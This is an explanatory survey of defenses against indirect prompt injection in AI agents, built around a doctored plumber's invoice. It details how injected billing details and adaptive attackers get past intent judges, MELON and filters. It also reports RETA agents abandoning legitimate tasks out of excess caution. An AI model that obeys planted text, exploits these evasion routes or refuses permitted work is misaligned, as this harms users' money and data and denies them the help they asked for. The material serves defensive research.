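# Provenance tracking versus intent comparison as defenses against indirect prompt injection

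## Indirect prompt injection and the two ways to check an action

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools such as an email client or a banking interface and reading the results until they have finished a task. The attacker reaches the agent only indirectly, by planting instructions in something it will read while serving an honest user, such as a web page, a shared file or an invoice. If the agent follows those instructions, it acts with the user's permissions and can leak a document or send a payment to a stranger.

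Many defenses filter out text that looks like injected commands, or train the model to ignore it. Two other families check the action the agent is about to take. Intent comparison checks whether that action serves the user's request. Provenance tracking records which sources influenced the action and uses that record to decide whether to allow it. The two can give different results for the same payment, and whether they do depends largely on how much the user left for the agent to find out.

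### The agent loop

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent loop formally. At each step the model receives a context containing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's task, every action the agent has taken so far, and every observation (whatever the tools have returned). The model then produces its next action, which is some text plus a possibly empty set of tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a function with chosen arguments, such as a transfer with the amount set to 240 and the recipient set to account B. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the context. The run ends when the model produces an action with no tool calls.

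So the model never moves money itself. It emits a request and separate code carries it out, which allows a defense to intervene between the two. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the moment when the agent has proposed an action but nothing has happened yet the commitment point. Both intent comparison and provenance tracking usually decide at this point whether to allow the action.

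The context also accumulates, so an invoice the agent opened at step two can still affect what it does at step nine. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), contrasts agents with conventional programs, which have isolated interfaces for different kinds of input. An agent keeps the operator's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email in one memory, with only textual separators between them.

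### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Indirect prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command first so that whatever the visitor types can only fill a slot in it. This works because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can separate a command from a value. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that natural language has no such grammar. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

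David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, goes further and calls the comparison with SQL dangerous. A language model only ever predicts the "next token" (a small chunk of text) from the text so far, so the clean fix may never come. The post recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged outsider can talk into acting on their behalf.

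How bad is the confusion? Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, gave the question a definition. Take a model g, a task s, some data d, and a short probe instruction x. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ],

the average difference D between the model's output when the probe sits among the data and its output when the probe sits among the instructions. A model that simply glued its two inputs together would score zero. Nobody can compute this directly, so the team built probes with a tell-tale word. In one, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the paragraph also contains a request for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" turns up in the output, the model has answered the request instead of analysing it. The practical score takes the probes that the model obeys when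 they sit in the instructions, and counts the share it leaves alone when they sit in the data. On a set of 9,160 such items no model reached high separation. Better prompts and fine-tuning either helped little or made the model less useful.

Those models date from 2024, and many newer ones resist crude injections, but more recent evidence suggests that the underlying confusion persists. Chat systems mark who is speaking with role tags such as system, user and tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical web text wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then put text written in the style of a model's private reasoning inside user tags. Despite the tags, the classifiers on average gave it an 85% probability of being the model's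 own reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attack success rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but in a related experiment the team removed the injected text's imitative style while keeping its content, and success fell from 61% to 10%.

Some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) describes an architecture that represents, from the first layer onward, which tokens the model may treat as instructions. This improves separation scores even without safety training, but a better score doesn't guarantee that the model will resist every injection. Checking the action instead is meant to protect, for example, a bank account even when injected text fools the model.

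### What the attacker can and cannot touch

Any claim about such a check depends on a threat model, a statement of whom the defender trusts and what the attacker can do. In the usual threat model, which Narisetty and colleagues set out, the defender trusts the system prompt, the user's direct input and the enforcement code that runs or blocks tool calls. Everything else is untrusted, including web pages, file contents, emails, tool results, saved memory and messages from other agents. A tool can work correctly and still return text written by an attacker. For example, a banking tool that returns the user's transactions also returns the descriptions that strangers typed into them.

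The attacker can write anything into at least one place the agent will read, but cannot alter the user's request, the model's weights or the enforcement code. The attacker's knowledge varies by study. He and colleagues assume the attacker knows every technical detail of the defense except secret credentials, and they distinguish a static attacker, who writes the injection in advance, from an adaptive one, who watches what the agent does and revises the injection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a weaker adaptive attacker, who does not know which defense is running and sees only whether an attempt worked.

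Security people divide what needs protecting into integrity and confidentiality. Integrity here means that consequential actions happen only on the authority of someone entitled to order them, so a transfer of the user's money to the attacker's account breaks it. Confidentiality means that private information reaches only those entitled to read it, so an email that sends the user's bank statements to the attacker breaks it.

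Ma and colleagues also distinguish two things an attacker may want from the agent: a call to a tool the user never asked for, such as sending an email during a request to check the calendar, or a call to the right tool with the attacker's arguments. The second is harder to notice because a log of tool names would look the same as it would without an attack.

Trusting the user's input is a simplification that fails when users paste text from elsewhere. If a user copies a paragraph from a web page into the chat, it arrives as trusted input, and Narisetty and colleagues note that any scheme based on labels then starts with a wrong label.

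### Two questions about a proposed action

Suppose the agent proposes a transfer to account C, which belongs to the attacker. Intent comparison checks whether this action follows from the user's request. He et al. similarly say that a defender should reason about whether the next set of tool calls follows from the user's task. This helps because the attacker can reword an injection endlessly but cannot change the request against which actions are checked. However, the defense has to interpret the request, usually with another language model, and the request has to contain enough information to interpret.

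Provenance tracking checks what influenced the action and its arguments. In *ToolFence* (2026), for example, the controlling software records one of three origins for each argument of a tool call: the value appears word for word in the user's request, it was copied from the output of a named tool, or the model produced it. For the transfer to C, the entry for "recipient" would name the tool that read the invoice. A fuller record would also cover the decision to make a transfer at all, which is harder to trace because a decision is not a string that can be searched for.

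Checking an action requires a rule as well as a record. Yan and colleagues divide what the agent has seen into trusted observations (the request, the operator's policy and the tool descriptions) and external ones (everything it read while working, and anything it wrote after reading). They define an action as admissible when trusted observations authorise its operation and target, while its other arguments may draw support from either kind. In their example, a user asks the agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice also names account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but not the recipient.

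That rule already mixes the two questions, since working out what the user authorised means reading the request. Many real systems mix them too, but it helps to consider the pure forms. A pure intent checker compares the action with what the user wanted, regardless of where the digits of account C came from. A pure provenance tracker can work without any information about what the user wanted. It records that the digits came from a file and applies a rule on whether digits from files may specify a payee.

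### One invoice, three requests

A single example is enough to keep both approaches honest. A plumber has done some work and is owed 240 euros, payable to account B. The agent can read the user's files and email, and it can make bank transfers. An attacker has managed to write into the content the agent will read, so that the invoice or the email, besides its genuine details, names account C as the place to send the money. The user might phrase the request in any of these ways:

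- (a) "Pay 240 euros to account B for the plumber's invoice."
- (b) "Pay the plumber's invoice."
- (c) "Deal with whatever the plumber's email asks."

In (a), the agent does not need the invoice to make the payment, but it may well open the file anyway, for instance to copy a reference number. In (b), it has to open the file because the amount and the account appear nowhere else. In (c), the user has not mentioned a payment.

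Ma and colleagues sort requests along the same axis, by how much the user leaves to outside content.

| Request | What the user's words settle | What the agent takes from the content | Category in Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The action, the amount and the payee | Nothing it needs for the payment | Fully specified |
| (b) | The action | The amount and the payee | Parameters open |
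| (c) | Only that the agent should act on the email | The action itself, with its amount and payee | Action open |

The account number also comes from different places in the three cases. In (a), B appears in the user's message and C appears only in the file. In (b), B and C both come from the same file. In (c), both come from the same email, which is also where the idea of making a payment came from.

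The attacker's text can be a command addressed to the agent or a line of billing details with the wrong account in it. Ma and colleagues traced a run on a similar bill in which a filter removed the command version but let the billing-details version through unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

### AgentDojo, the common test bed

Much of the evidence on these defenses comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four workplaces: an office suite with email, calendar and cloud storage, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The tools read and change the state of the simulation, so an email that the agent sends lands in an outbox. One of the 97 user tasks is to pay a bill from a named file, an example of wording (b). Each injection task is an attacker's goal. One banking goal is to make the agent send the attacker money with a transfer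 description that reveals which music service the user subscribes to, which would break both integrity and confidentiality in a single call.

Within each workplace, the benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task, and the number of injection tasks depends on the version. The original paper has 27 (6 in the office suite, 5 in Slack, 7 in travel and 9 in banking), which produce 629 pairs. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the UK AI Security Institute's port of version 1.2.1, lists 14 for the office suite and the same numbers elsewhere, for a total of 35, and *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 pairs. At least some of the added tasks came from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government fork that added office tasks about mass data theft, which the original project later adopted. The change shifts the averages because the office suite's share of the pairs rose from 38% to 59%.

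*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the injected text sits inside realistic material, where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email or the contents of a file. Code then checks what happened by inspecting the final state of the simulation. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

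They report three measures. Utility, or benign utility, is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of attacked pairs in which it completes the user's task without any adversarial side effects. Attack success rate is the share of attacked pairs in which the attacker's goal is met. For the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the leaderboard figures were about 69%, 50% and 48%, respectively. A defense that aborts every suspicious run can lower the attack success rate, but this reduces utility under attack. Definitions vary slightly between papers. *SecOPD* treats utility under attack as success on the user's task, regardless of side effects, and notes that this measure and attack success are not mutually exclusive, so an agent that paid both the plumber and the attacker would count towards both.

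AgentDojo's tasks are mostly short, averaging about three steps according to *AgentDyn* (2026), and they are unevenly spread across the three wordings. Ma and colleagues classified the 57 user tasks in the banking, Slack and travel suites and found 17 fully specified, 36 with open parameters and only 4 with an open action. Wang and colleagues agree that requests like (c) are scarce in AgentDojo, the benchmark that most of these defenses report. Their complaint that existing benchmarks concentrate on tasks the prompt fully specifies seems to contradict Ma's count, but their concern is with tasks where the agent must decide what to do from what it reads.

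## Asking whether an action serves the user's request

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) turned intent comparison into a step-by-step procedure with a language model as the judge. Later designs differ mainly in whether a separate model or the agent itself makes the comparison, and in how much untrusted text the comparing model receives.

### Scoring each step against the user's tasks

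Injected instructions don't have to look harmful. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a user asks for the preparation steps for spaghetti carbonara from a menu, and a line in the menu's footer tells the agent to give full instructions and costs for every dish. That line contains nothing for a harmful-content filter to catch. Jia and colleagues prefer to check whether an instruction serves the user's task, regardless of its tone.

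Task Shield, their implementation, first has a model extract every instruction from every message, including instructions that are implied or embedded in other text. The model also turns questions into instructions, so a question about where a dinner is taking place becomes a task to find the location. The user's requests go into a list of user tasks. The defense then compares that list with the instructions inside tool results, the agent's own plans, and its tool calls.

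Let T be the list and H the conversation so far. An instruction e meets the alignment condition when

ContributesTo(e, t | H) = True for at least one t in T,

meaning that e helps achieve something the user asked for. A strict yes or no would be awkward, since agents often take exploratory steps. So the judge gives a score c(e, t) from 0 to 1 for each user task, and the defense adds the scores up:

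C(e) = Σ c(e, t), summed over every t in T.

If the user wants a meeting room, Task Shield gives a high score to a call that checks room availability. If the user wants to share the project budget, a search through recent files gets a middling score, because it is a sensible attempt that may find nothing. Task Shield treats an instruction as misaligned only when its total score is zero.

Task Shield then blocks a misaligned tool call and sends the agent feedback that names the problem, explains the risk and repeats the user's tasks. The agent gets several rounds to revise. When the misaligned instruction is in a tool result, Task Shield adds a warning but passes on the original text. The injection therefore stays in the agent's context, and the defense relies heavily on the later check of the tool call.

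On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and judge, this defense reduced attack success from 47.69% to 2.07% under the strongest of three fixed attacks. Utility under attack rose from 50.08% to 69.79%, since an agent that drops the attacker's task can continue with the user's. An injection detector cut attack success to 7.95% but lowered utility under attack to 21.14%.

The 2.07% is 13 of 629 attacked runs, and 9 of those 13 were in the banking suite. The pattern was similar with GPT-4o-mini, where banking accounted for 9 of 14. This is probably because in banking both the user and the attacker often want a transfer, so the attacker's call looks more like the user's. The attack texts were also written in advance, and each case was run only once. Jia and colleagues list adaptive attacks and weaker judge models among the method's weaknesses.

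### Auditing the whole run

A hijack can also unfold over several steps that each look reasonable. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation describes a judge that reads the agent's entire execution trace, including its reasoning, and compares it with the user's stated objective. The judge uses a few-shot prompt, which is a prompt that includes a few worked examples. AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source security framework whose other two parts are PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that screens incoming text, and CodeShield, which looks for flaws in generated code.

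*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls its intent check, AlignmentCheck, "still experimental", although Meta uses the framework in production. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Cybersecurity for Agents*, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% with it. The 1.7% figure is for the whole system, so AlignmentCheck doesn't account for all of the reduction. Vaughan (2026), in *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*, gives a success rate of 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone, and reports that the combined system lowered utility from 47.7% to 42.7%.

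On a private Meta dataset, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. Whether 2.5% is tolerable depends on how common attacks are. If one run in a thousand contained an attack and those rates held, users would see about 30 false alarms for every attack caught.

Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft re-tested AlignmentCheck on more than 10,000 finished AgentDojo runs (*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, 2026). Its AUROC was 0.909. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. Their own detector reached 0.949. It compares the run with an "Intent Profile" rather than with the current request. They extract this description of what the agent is for and what it may do from the organisation's policies and the agent's configuration. They point out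 that Task Shield and AlignmentCheck both judge actions only against the user's request, so either could allow an action that the user wants but the agent's owner never intended.

Developers can already use checks of this kind. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* guardrail tests whether each function call fits the user's goal before it runs, and checks the function's output afterwards. In Claude Code, a coding agent, a classifier reviews tool calls in place of permission prompts. It targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so it isn't a pure intent check. It doesn't review file reads, text searches or other tools that can't change anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, explains that the agent falls back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's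 earlier announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or context is missing, and may occasionally block harmless ones.

### Training the agent to check itself

RETA, the method that He and colleagues propose, trains the agent to write a justification before each set of tool calls, and uses no separate judge at runtime. The justification should identify any attempt in the latest tool result to redirect the agent, and show that the planned calls follow from the user's task alone.

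He et al. criticise Task Shield for relying on a model's default instruction following, and for having no step that checks whether the next action follows from the task. The first criticism seems fair, because Task Shield's judge is a prompted off-the-shelf model that was not trained to withstand an attacker. The second is hard to reconcile with Task Shield's tool-call check, which scores every call.

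The first of RETA's two training stages, Stage I, produces attacks. An attacker model tries injections on a frozen, undefended copy of the agent and learns by reinforcement learning which ones earn a reward. In a pilot that rewarded only success, the attacker settled on two templates, and an agent trained on its output became more vulnerable to an unseen family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

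So RETA also rewards novelty. One model describes the strategy behind each injection, and another rates from 1 to 5 how well a dictionary of 32 learned strategies explains it. For a rating s, the diversity reward is 1 − (s − 1)/4, so a fully familiar strategy gets no diversity reward. The dictionary is updated every 50 training steps, and RETA adds every successful injection to the defender's training set.

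Stage II trains the defender. It starts from runs in which the undefended agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The model rewrites these as demonstrations in which it completes only the user's task and explains why. The agent then trains on the Stage I attacks with reinforcement learning. It earns rewards for not completing the attacker's task, for completing the user's, and (with a lower weight) for sound justifications. Without the reward for completing the user's task, an agent could stay safe by refusing everything.

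He and colleagues tested the result with six adaptive attacks, none of which can see inside the model. TAP, Strategy and Genetic Search rewrite injections and keep the promising ones. AutoInject, RL-Hammer and PISmith train an attacker model separately for each case. Because these attacks are expensive, the team ran them on 40 AgentDojo cases, ten per suite, favouring cases in which the undefended model had already fallen for a simple attack. The averages over the six attacks were:

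| Defense | Qwen3-4B: attack success | Qwen3-4B: utility under attack | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 57.5% | 14.2% | 47.1% |
| MetaSecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 5.00% | 47.9% |
| RETA | 2.92% | 55.8% | 3.75% | 49.2% |

MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to give less weight to instructions in tool results, was the best of the seven other defenses. On Qwen, RETA is much more secure (7 of 240 attacks succeed, compared with 30 for MetaSecAlign), but it completes far fewer user tasks. On Llama, 9 attacks succeed against RETA and 12 against MetaSecAlign, a difference too small to say much about. Both models are small, and the results may not carry over to the larger ones that companies deploy.

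Reasoning about the task helps a good deal against fixed attacks, but most of the protection against an attacker who adapts seems to need the rest of the training too. In a simpler version that only imitates demonstrations, adding the justifications cut the success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.19%, and that of Genetic Search, an adaptive attack, from 40.0% to 27.5%. The full method brought Genetic Search down to 7.5%.

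The team also measured how much the results of the seven other defenses depended on the attacks being fixed. On Qwen, the average of each defense's worst result rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On Llama, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some of this comes from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on the 40 vulnerable ones. Even with no defense, the worst result on Qwen rose from 46.2% to 57.5%. But the choice of cases can't account for the rise for PIGuard, a filter whose worst result went from 5.7% to 50.0%. None of the seven compares actions with the user's request the way Task Shield and AlignmentCheck do, so the experiment doesn't show how well those two would withstand adaptive attacks.

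In some of RETA's remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. The same model writes the justification and the tool call, and nothing forces them to agree. In other failures, the model refused to use information from a tool result even though the user's task required it, and abandoned the task. Writing justifications also raised Qwen's token use on clean Slack tasks from 13,000 to about 22,600 per run, and its time from 3.5 to 9.4 seconds.

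### The plumber's invoice

Under wording (a), the user's task is to pay 240 euros to account B. Suppose the agent reads the doctored invoice and proposes a transfer to C. Task Shield prompts the judge to give a zero to any call whose arguments are inconsistent with the task. The judge can compare C with B and should block the transfer, whether the attacker wrote a command or false billing details. Jia and colleagues give a similar example, in which the user wants to email Alice and the agent addresses the message to Bob.

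Under wording (b), the task is only to pay the plumber's invoice. A judge could reasonably score a transfer of 240 euros to C as 1, because the amount is right and the agent had just opened the invoice. The judge may detect a crude command in the tool result, but if the attacker instead changed the billing details, there is no command to detect and the run looks like an agent paying the plumber.

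A smarter judge wouldn't fix this, because the request lacks the information. "Pay the plumber's invoice" mentions neither account, so a judge that sees only the request and the action has no basis for treating a transfer to B differently from a transfer to C. It has to allow both or stop both. RETA's rule that calls must follow from the user's task alone has the same problem. A strict reading of the rule blocks the honest payment, while a loose reading allows the dishonest one. The over-cautious failures that He and colleagues found look like the strict reading.

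Requests like (b) also seem riskier to begin with. In the banking suite with no defense, Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 13.9% of cases when the request was fully specified, 23.2% when it had open parameters, and 66.7% when the user left the action itself open, as in (c).

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) checks for malicious arguments in otherwise plausible actions. It predicts which tools the agent is likely to call next, but it examines a call's arguments even when it expected the tool. It searches earlier tool results for passages that resemble the arguments and gives the five closest to a verifier model. If the verifier finds an injection, the defense masks the passage containing it and has the agent choose its action again.

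For (b), the search would probably find the line that names account C. This gives the verifier the relevant evidence directly, which is better than making a judge find it in a long trace. But the verifier still has to decide whether the line is malicious, and a false account number looks much like a true one.

A defender could also give the judge more information that the attacker can't write. The Intent Profile of Copty and colleagues can include limits on a tool's parameters, so a company could restrict payments to suppliers in its own register. That would stop C if the register is accurate and the attacker can't edit it. It would also block the first payment to any new plumber, and a household is unlikely to keep such a register.

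### When loosely related actions pass

Task Shield's threshold is zero, so a score of 0.1 from the judge on one user task is enough to let an instruction through, even if it scores zero on all the others. If a user asks for five things in a message, an irrelevant call has five chances to get a positive score.

The carbonara example shows how easily this could happen. An instruction to give preparation steps for every dish would, among other things, produce the steps for carbonara. A judge could fairly decide that it contributes something to the user's task, and then the instruction passes. The judge's prompt does say to give a zero to steps that are prominently unnecessary. Yet a sample answer in the same prompt gives 0.5 to an instruction that it describes as related but "unnecessary or unrelated to achieving the primary task". With a zero threshold, 0.5 is a pass. (The separate prompt for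 tool calls has a better example, with a score of 0 for wrong arguments.)

The published algorithm has a parameter for the threshold, but raising it would start to block useful exploratory steps, such as the search for the budget file. Adding the scores causes a further problem, because ten weak connections of 0.1 would count as much as one essential step. Using the highest single score would avoid that, but it still wouldn't separate a legitimate lookup from one that an attacker suggested. An attacker who knows about the check can choose actions that resemble preparation for the user's task, such as opening a related file or writing to a related contact.

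### Hiding untrusted text from the judge

The judge in Task Shield reads the conversation history, and AlignmentCheck reads the whole trace, so both read text that the attacker may have written. An attacker can use that text to argue to both the agent and the judge that a transfer is a necessary step. Task Shield's experiments used the same model in both roles, which probably increases the risk, since wording that misleads the agent may also mislead an identical judge. The prompts include a warning that information from tools may be untrustworthy, but they also instruct the judge to fill gaps in the user's request from the history. For (b), the missing detail is the account number, and the history that supplies it includes the attacker's invoice.

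One way to protect the judge is to keep untrusted text away from it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's browser does this. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each proposed action. It sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. After a rejection, the planning model gets feedback and tries again, and repeated failures can return control to the user. Parker argues that web content can't poison the critic directly, and that the critic has less context but also a simpler job. Some indirect influence seems possible, because an action's details can include a link or name that the agent copied from a page.

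Hiding the conversation history from the judge makes it harder to manipulate, but also removes information it needs whenever a request depends on something the agent has read. Suppose a user asks the agent to complete the tasks on a to-do list, and the list includes paying the electricity bill. A judge that can't see the list can't determine whether the payment serves the request. Jia and colleagues use this example to explain why their judge considers the conversation history.

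A judge without access to the plumber's invoice can't even check that the payment amount matches. Chrome handles payments by having the agent try to pause so the user can approve or complete the step. The attacker's text hasn't already influenced the user, who under (a) would have a good chance of noticing the wrong account. Under (b), the user may never have seen the plumber's account number and would have to check it against the invoice, which also names C.

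## Testing whether untrusted text caused an action

A defense can run the agent again with part of its context removed or changed and check whether it proposes the same call. This avoids asking a judge to read a transcript that the attacker may have partly written. The test is an experimental form of provenance tracking that requires no data labels, and because it compares decisions, it can detect influence that leaves no copied text behind. NeuroTaint also uses a causal test to look for this kind of influence, but does so offline. The difficulty is that when the user has told the agent to look something up, a legitimate answer also causes the action.

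### Masking the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from an observation about successful attacks: the agent's next action stops depending on what the user asked for. If T is the user's task, A the agent's past actions and O the tool results, then under a successful injection

P(next action | T, A, O) ≈ P(next action | O).

MELON therefore hides the user's task and checks whether the agent still makes the same tool call. At each step it runs the agent twice. The original run proceeds normally, while the masked run receives all the tool results so far in one block, with the neutral task of summarising them and following any instructions they contain. In the masked run, the agent should write a summary without calling any tools unless the results contain an injection, in which case it should follow the injected instructions.

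MELON keeps every call from the masked run in a cache, because in the original run the agent may finish the user's task before it turns to the attacker's. An embedding model converts each call into a vector, so that calls with similar meanings get similar vectors. If a new call in the original run has a similarity above 0.8 to any cached call, MELON ends the run. For transfers it compares only the recipient and the amount, and for emails only the recipients. Many injections that work in the masked run fail in the original one, so a simpler rule that raised an alarm whenever the masked run called a tool would interrupt agents that were already resisting.

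On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four fixed attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. Utility fell from 69.08% to 58.78% under attack and from 80.41% to 68.04% without an attack. A variant that also repeats the user's request after each tool result recovered much of the lost utility, reaching 76.29% on clean tasks with an attack success rate of 0.32%. MELON's second run roughly doubles the number of model calls.

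MELON raised false alarms on 9 of 97 clean tasks (9.28%). One was AgentDojo's bill-paying task, which is wording (b) with an honest invoice. The bill includes a line requesting a bank transfer to a given account. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, since the user has told the agent to act on instructions that nobody has verified. They're right about the risk, but an honest bill and a doctored one would set off the same alarm, which would block the plumber's payment in both cases.

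The title of the paper calls the defense provable. The proof concerns a version that repeats the masked run with n different neutral prompts and averages the similarity scores. If harmless actions have an expected score of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value) gives a false-alarm rate of at most

exp(−2n(θ − μ)²),

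and a matching formula covers missed attacks. This requires μ to be below θ. For the honest bill it is probably above, because the masked run tends to produce the very transfer the user wanted. Adding more prompts would then only make the false alarm more certain.

### Weakening the commands but keeping the facts

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request unchanged and varies the untrusted text. It classifies a tool call as intent-supported if the user's task, given what has happened so far, justifies it. A call is observation-driven if the agent would make it only because tool results influenced it more than the task warrants. Under these definitions, tool results may supply evidence and parameters but may not steer the agent.

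To make this measurable, they define the control effect of the tool results on a call c as

log p(c) − log p₀(c),

where p(c) is the probability of the call in the real context and p₀(c) is its probability in an ideal context where the tool results still inform the agent but no longer direct it. Nobody can construct that context exactly, and the APIs of commercial models don't expose the probabilities. AttriGuard approximates the comparison in four steps:

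1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it.
2. A second model rewrites the newest tool results. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences, and commands into third-person descriptions of what the text says. A stricter setting also deletes claims that one action is a precondition for another.
3. The agent receives the user's task, its own past actions unchanged, and the rewritten results, and proposes its next action again. Fixing the past actions stops the two runs from drifting apart for unrelated reasons.
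4. If the new proposal includes the same call with the same arguments, the held call goes ahead. If only the tool matches, a model judges whether the difference in arguments is acceptable given the user's task. If the tool is missing, AttriGuard blocks the call and returns an empty result with a warning.

An agent that always works from the rewritten text loses details that its tool calls need. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, this approach gave 54.35% utility under attack, compared with 66.96% for the full method.

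AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four fixed attacks on AgentDojo to 0% with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Utility on clean tasks rose from 57.61% to 67.39% on Gemini and fell from 59.78% to 54.35% on Llama. Llama's losses were largest in the travel suite, where tasks can take up to 18 tool calls and each call is another chance for the two runs to differ. Average time per task rose from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds on Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds on Llama.

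The team then let an attacker who knew the defense and could see its decisions make up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. On Gemini, this attacker succeeded in 4 cases against AttriGuard and 50 against MELON, which had stopped every fixed attack on the same cases. With 500 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 55 cases against MELON and still only 4 against AttriGuard. The gap is consistent with MELON's design, which detects an injection only if it also works without the user's request. An attacker who ties the injection closely to that request can keep it from showing up in the masked run, where the request is hidden.

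In all of AttriGuard's few failures, including 6 on Llama, the attacker's goal was to get the agent to visit a website. The successful injections contained a statement that more information was available at the site but no command, and the agent visited the site in both runs.

A false line of billing details works the same way. The rewriting model is told not to change any names, numbers, dates or IDs, so the rewritten invoice would still contain account C. Under wording (b), the agent would probably propose the same transfer to C, and AttriGuard would let it through. He, Zhu and colleagues place such cases outside the defense's scope, which excludes any call where the user authorises content that the attacker can edit to fully determine the action or argument the attacker wants. They removed 62 of 944 AgentDojo pairs from their tests on these and related grounds. They argue that in heavily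 delegated tasks the attribution is still correct but can't by itself verify that the content is authentic.

### Removing one piece at a time

*CausalArmor* puts a number on each source's contribution. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use leave-one-out attribution, which measures how much less likely a call becomes when one piece of the context is missing. For a proposed call Y, a context C and a piece X, which is either the user's request or a single tool result,

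Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

They divide this by the length of the call in tokens, so that long calls don't get larger scores. The test runs only at privileged calls, meaning those with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending a message or writing a file. CausalArmor flags a tool result S when

Δ(S) > Δ(user's request) − τ.

With the default τ = 0, the check flags a call when the tool result contributes more to it than the user's request does. Raising τ flags more calls. Because many commercial models don't return the necessary probabilities, a smaller open model (Gemma 3 12B) scores the main model's proposed call. It can score all the shortened contexts in one batch, which keeps the check fast.

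When CausalArmor flags a tool result, it cleans the result rather than blocking the agent's call outright. Another model removes instructions from the result while keeping facts relevant to the request. CausalArmor then blanks out any reasoning the agent wrote after reading the original result, and the agent chooses its action again. Blanking out the reasoning helps because the agent may already have adopted the attacker's goal as its own plan. Without this step, average attack success was 1.75%, compared with 0.29% for the full method.

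With Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 5.06% to 0.11%. Tasks without an attack took 22% longer, and utility on them fell from 92.78% to 86.60%. CausalArmor also cut attack success from 88.87% to 3.65% on part of DoomArena, a benchmark in which an attacking model reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's database as it goes.

Kim and colleagues also prove a bound. For a run of T steps with M possible malicious privileged actions,

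P(attack succeeds) ≤ T · M · exp(−(β + γ)).

The bound rests on two assumptions. The first is that without the cleaned text, the log-probability of the action the user wants exceeds that of every malicious action by at least β > 0. The second is that the cleaned text adds at least γ > 0 more to the log-probability of the wanted action than to that of any malicious one. Together, these make the gap at least β + γ, so each malicious action has a probability of at most exp(−(β + γ)). Summing over malicious actions and steps gives the bound, which is informative only when β + γ is larger than log(T · M), or about 3.9 for ten steps and five malicious actions.

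Neither assumption seems to hold for wording (b) with a false account number. Without the invoice, the agent has no account number, so it is about as unlikely to produce B as C, and β is close to zero. A cleaned invoice that still names C supports the payment to C, which makes γ negative. Kim and colleagues offer indirect evidence for the assumptions, namely that models do well on clean tasks and that injected text loses most of its influence after cleaning. They describe the guarantee as conditional and recommend CausalArmor as one layer among several.

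They also acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over several tool results so that none stands out. Leave-one-out tests are generally weak against duplication. If the plumber's email and the invoice both name account C, removing only one changes little.

### The honest account number is a cause too

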